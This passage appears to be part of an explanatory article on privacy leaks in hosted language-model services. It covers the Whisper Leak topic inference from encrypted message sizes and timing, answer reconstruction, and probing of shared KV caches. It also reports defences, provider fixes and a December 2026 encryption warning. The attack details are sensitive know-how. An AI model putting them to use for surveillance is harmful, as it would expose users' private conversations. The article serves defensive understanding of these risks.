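The providers lose money too. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At $25 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $25 million, though much of the traffic was probably input, which costs less. A company that wants to look successful has a reason to keep such customers, so Anthropic's willingness to lose them is some evidence that it takes the copying seriously. But it would also have a reason to turn them away if it mainly wanted to slow its competitors.

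## Whisper Leak: what encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who only watches a user's internet connection can sometimes work out what a conversation is about without breaking its encryption. This doesn't require an account, unlike the collection of Claude's answers by companies accused of copying it.

A model on the user's own computer can answer without sending anything over a network. With a hosted model, every prompt and answer passes through equipment that other people control, such as a café's Wi-Fi router and an internet provider's cables. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption used for secure web pages, stops these people from reading the text, but they can still see which service the user is connected to, how large each message is and when it arrives.

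### One message per token

TLS adds a roughly fixed number of bytes to whatever it encrypts:

size of encrypted message = size of original text + constant

Most providers stream answers, often with one token per message. When each message holds one token, an observer can subtract the constant overhead from each encrypted message's size to get the length of every token in order. If the provider sent each answer in one piece, the observer would learn little more than its total length and how long it took. Running the model in an isolated machine that hides prompts from the provider's staff doesn't prevent this leak, because the observer measures the traffic outside that machine.

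Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used these lengths to reconstruct answers. A huge number of sentences fit any sequence of lengths, so they trained a language model on examples of the assistant's writing style to pick the most likely one, given the earlier sentences. Against OpenAI's and Microsoft's assistants, they accurately reconstructed 29% of answers and inferred the topic of 55%.

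In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tried to identify the topic of the prompt, rather than the words of the answer, from the whole pattern of message sizes and the time between messages. Their method also works to some extent when a provider sends several tokens at a time, which hides their individual lengths.

### Picking out one topic

The target topic was whether money laundering is legal. McDonald and Bar Or had a language model write 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each version 100 times to 28 hosted models. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the encrypted answers and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. They kept back 20 of the 100 versions to test the classifiers on wordings that weren't in the training data. The classifiers estimated only whether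 a conversation was on the target topic and did not recover any text.

Two measures matter here. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. The main score in the paper averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. Seventeen of the 28 models scored above 97%. (The text of the paper puts these 17 above 98%, but its own table doesn't support that.)

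The table shows selected results, using the best classifier for each model. The third column gives the paper's estimate of precision if about one conversation in 10,000 were on the topic and the observer accepted catching only 10% of those conversations.

| Model | Main score | Precision for a rare topic | Tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100% | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.6% | 100% | 1 |
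| GPT-4o mini from Microsoft | 93.4% | 2.3% | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 2.3% | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.5% | 0.3% | 55 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 0.1% | 2 |

GPT-4o mini appears twice with different results, so the leak depends on the serving system as well as the model.

The jump from 2.3% to 100% is less dramatic than it looks. The paper's figures fit a test with about 2,340 background conversations, a fifth of the total. One false alarm among those corresponds to about 4.3 in 10,000. If the observer catches 10% of target conversations, that is 0.1 correct flags for every 10,000 background conversations, and precision is:

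0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 4.3) ≈ 2.3%

Four models have exactly this figure, so each was one mistake short of a perfect score. A test of this size can't show that false alarms are rare enough for 100% precision in real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution, because they extrapolated from a test that was much more balanced than real traffic.

Even an imperfect classifier could be useful to a government. If it caught half of the target conversations and wrongly flagged one in 2,340 of the others, about one flagged conversation in ten would be on the topic, compared with one in 10,000 of all conversations. An observer can also watch the same person for months and look for repeated flags. If the classifier wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000 and its errors are independent, someone who has 20 innocent conversations has about a 2% chance of one false flag but about a 0.02% chance of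 two. Microsoft gives protests, banned material, elections and journalism as examples of topics an oppressive government might look for.

The experiment was easier than real surveillance in other ways. Quora's questions cover topics as varied as rainbows and coding courses, so the classifier rarely had to distinguish money laundering from a similar topic such as tax evasion. An observer also has to collect training examples for each model and each topic. But McDonald and Bar Or tested only single questions, and a longer conversation might reveal more. When they collected 121,111 conversations with Microsoft's GPT-4o, the classifiers kept improving with more data.

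### What timing adds

Sizes revealed more than timing for most models. With one type of classifier, sizes alone gave a score of 100.0% for Mistral Large, while timing alone gave 64.3%. But for Microsoft's GPT-4.1 nano, timing alone reached 85.4%, so hiding the sizes wouldn't be enough.

Some of the timing information may come from speculative decoding. Several tokens become available at once when the small predictor has drafted them correctly, and fewer when it hasn't, so the timing depends on how predictable the text is. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which an observer used these patterns to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent, where guessing would be right 2% of the time. Accuracy was at least 77% for all four decoding methods when the output was generated with little randomness, and ranged from 24% to 99.6% with more randomness.

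### Padding, grouping and fake messages

McDonald and Bar Or tried three defences. The table shows how much each one reduced the classifier's score for GPT-4o mini, which they chose partly because the defences worked less well on it than on other models.

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data |
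| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Delay |
| Insert fake messages at random moments | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much data |

The first test used the model as hosted by Microsoft, the other two as hosted by OpenAI.

Padding that averaged 20 bytes per token would send an extra 400 bytes per second to someone who receives 20 tokens per second, which is negligible for almost any connection. Over DeepSeek's 168 billion tokens a day, the same padding would come to about 3.4 terabytes, five times as much as the text itself. That is a problem for a provider that limits outbound data to protect its weights, especially since encrypted weights look just like random padding. The provider can avoid the problem by adding the padding on a separate machine that never holds the weights.

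Sending five tokens at a time needs no extra data, but at 20 tokens per second it delays the first token of each group by 200 milliseconds. A person reading would barely notice, but the delay would be substantial in a live spoken conversation. In simulations, groups of five removed most of the risk for most models, but some real services remained vulnerable. The attack still scored 99% or more against Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which sent an average of 4.4 tokens per message.

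Fake messages don't delay the real ones, so McDonald and Bar Or prefer them to a stricter defence that makes every message the same size and sends messages at fixed intervals. With the stricter defence, an observer would learn only the time the answer ended, and the provider could hide even that by continuing to send empty messages for a while. But tokens would have to wait for the next interval, and the defence would use much more bandwidth. With messages of 1,500 bytes, a common maximum on the internet, sending 20 per second would use 30 kilobytes per second to carry about 80 bytes of text.

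### Which providers responded

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text to each streamed message. Information Security Buzz reports that the new field is called "obfuscation" at OpenAI and "p" at Mistral. Cloudflare, which also hosts AI models, had already introduced random padding after Weiss and colleagues' work. Google and Anthropic were sending several tokens at a time, probably for efficiency rather than privacy. Some providers declined to make changes and others never replied. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

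All the scores for the 28 models predate these fixes. McDonald and Bar Or tested the new padding on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini and concluded that the remaining risk was probably no longer practical with current techniques. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. They used only one of their three types of classifier and didn't report how well it could find a rare topic in padded traffic, which matters most for surveillance. The same type of classifier scored 92.9% with padding, slightly more than the 91.3% it had scored on this model without padding in the main experiment. The second experiment may have used a different mix of questions, but the comparison shows that the score alone is a poor measure of the remaining risk. Microsoft also has an interest in the answer, since it sells the service.

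### Caches that answer too quickly

Another leak comes from the KV cache, which lets a provider reuse its work when a new prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one. If customers share a cache, one of them can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send that text and time the response, without seeing anyone else's traffic. An unusually fast first token suggests that somebody else has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

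In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues looked for such caches at 17 providers in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters so that nobody else could have sent them. One account sent a prompt, sometimes repeatedly, and then a second account sent another prompt with the same first 95%. They collected 250 response times this way and compared them with 250 for entirely new prompts. They counted a difference as caching only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests.

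The test detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of them, unrelated customers shared a cache. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that turns text into numbers for search. The caches for GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku were shared only within a customer's organisation. The test can miss caches, since it detected none at DeepSeek, which had announced that it used one.

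The attack is hard to use against an ordinary conversation because the attacker has to guess the text from the first word. It is more worrying for forms and templates, such as a clinic's prompts that all start with the same instructions followed by a patient's name. An attacker who knows the instructions could try likely names. Response times also vary for other reasons, and the attacker can't simply repeat a guess to get a clearer result, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache.

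Gu and colleagues also inferred from the timings that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into numbers, processes each token without looking at later ones. OpenAI had not published this detail. A provider can reuse results for the start of a prompt only if the model works this way, and many embedding models do not.

Giving each user a separate cache removes the leak between users. A cache for each organisation is more efficient but lets coworkers learn about each other's prompts. After Gu and colleagues warned providers, at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations.

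Separate caches cost money when many customers send the same text. Suppose 1,000 customers use the same 10,000-token manual. With DeepSeek-V3, a shared cache would need about 700 megabytes, while separate ones would need 700 gigabytes. The provider would also have to process 10 million tokens instead of 10,000, which would take one of DeepSeek's machines about five minutes and cost less than $2 at the assumed rental price. Coding agents mostly reuse text from their own sessions, so they would lose little from separate caches. The provider can safely share a cache of the instructions it adds to everyone's prompts, because a fast response to those reveals nothing about any particular customer.

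### The encryption warning of December 2026

Whisper Leak and cache timing leave the encryption itself intact. On 2 December 2026, US agencies warned that some of that encryption may be weaker than people thought. The NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". In consultation with the companies, the agencies assessed that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

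The NSA was more forceful in a separate release the same day. It called the discoveries, together with expected progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The two messages are compatible if the danger is real but not yet close for most people.

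Neither the agencies nor the companies have said which methods are affected. Anthropic had published research on cryptography two days earlier, but a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Soghoian (2026) collects outside guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The software developer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's advice that someone may have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one widely used curve was "broken", but cryptographers use that word even for attacks that need far too much computing power to carry out. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts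 said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

Elliptic curves matter to hosted models because TLS commonly uses them at the start of a connection, when the user's device and the provider agree on a secret key. The device and provider then use this key to encrypt the conversation with a faster method. Someone who has recorded the whole connection and can later solve the mathematical problem behind the key agreement can recover the key and read the full prompt and answer, even if the traffic was padded.

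Spies therefore have a reason to store traffic they can't yet read, which is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA raised this possibility in *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023) and now says that adversaries are already doing it, according to CBS News. Text takes little space to store. At four bytes per token, everything DeepSeek's service received and sent in a day comes to about 3 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Much of it would be worthless by the time anyone could read it, but a medical history or the identity of a journalist's source can remain sensitive for decades.

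People usually worry that a powerful quantum computer will do the decrypting. None was known to exist in June 2026, according to the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026). If AI has found a method that works on ordinary computers, decryption could come sooner. Post-quantum encryption replaces the vulnerable first step with different mathematics, and the US standards agency NIST says it remains confident in that mathematics. But switching today protects only future conversations, and Soghoian warns that a rushed change could take important systems offline.

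Modern TLS uses a new key for each connection, so if breaking each key took a lot of computation, spies would have to choose which recorded connections to decrypt. A topic classifier like the one in Whisper Leak could help them choose.
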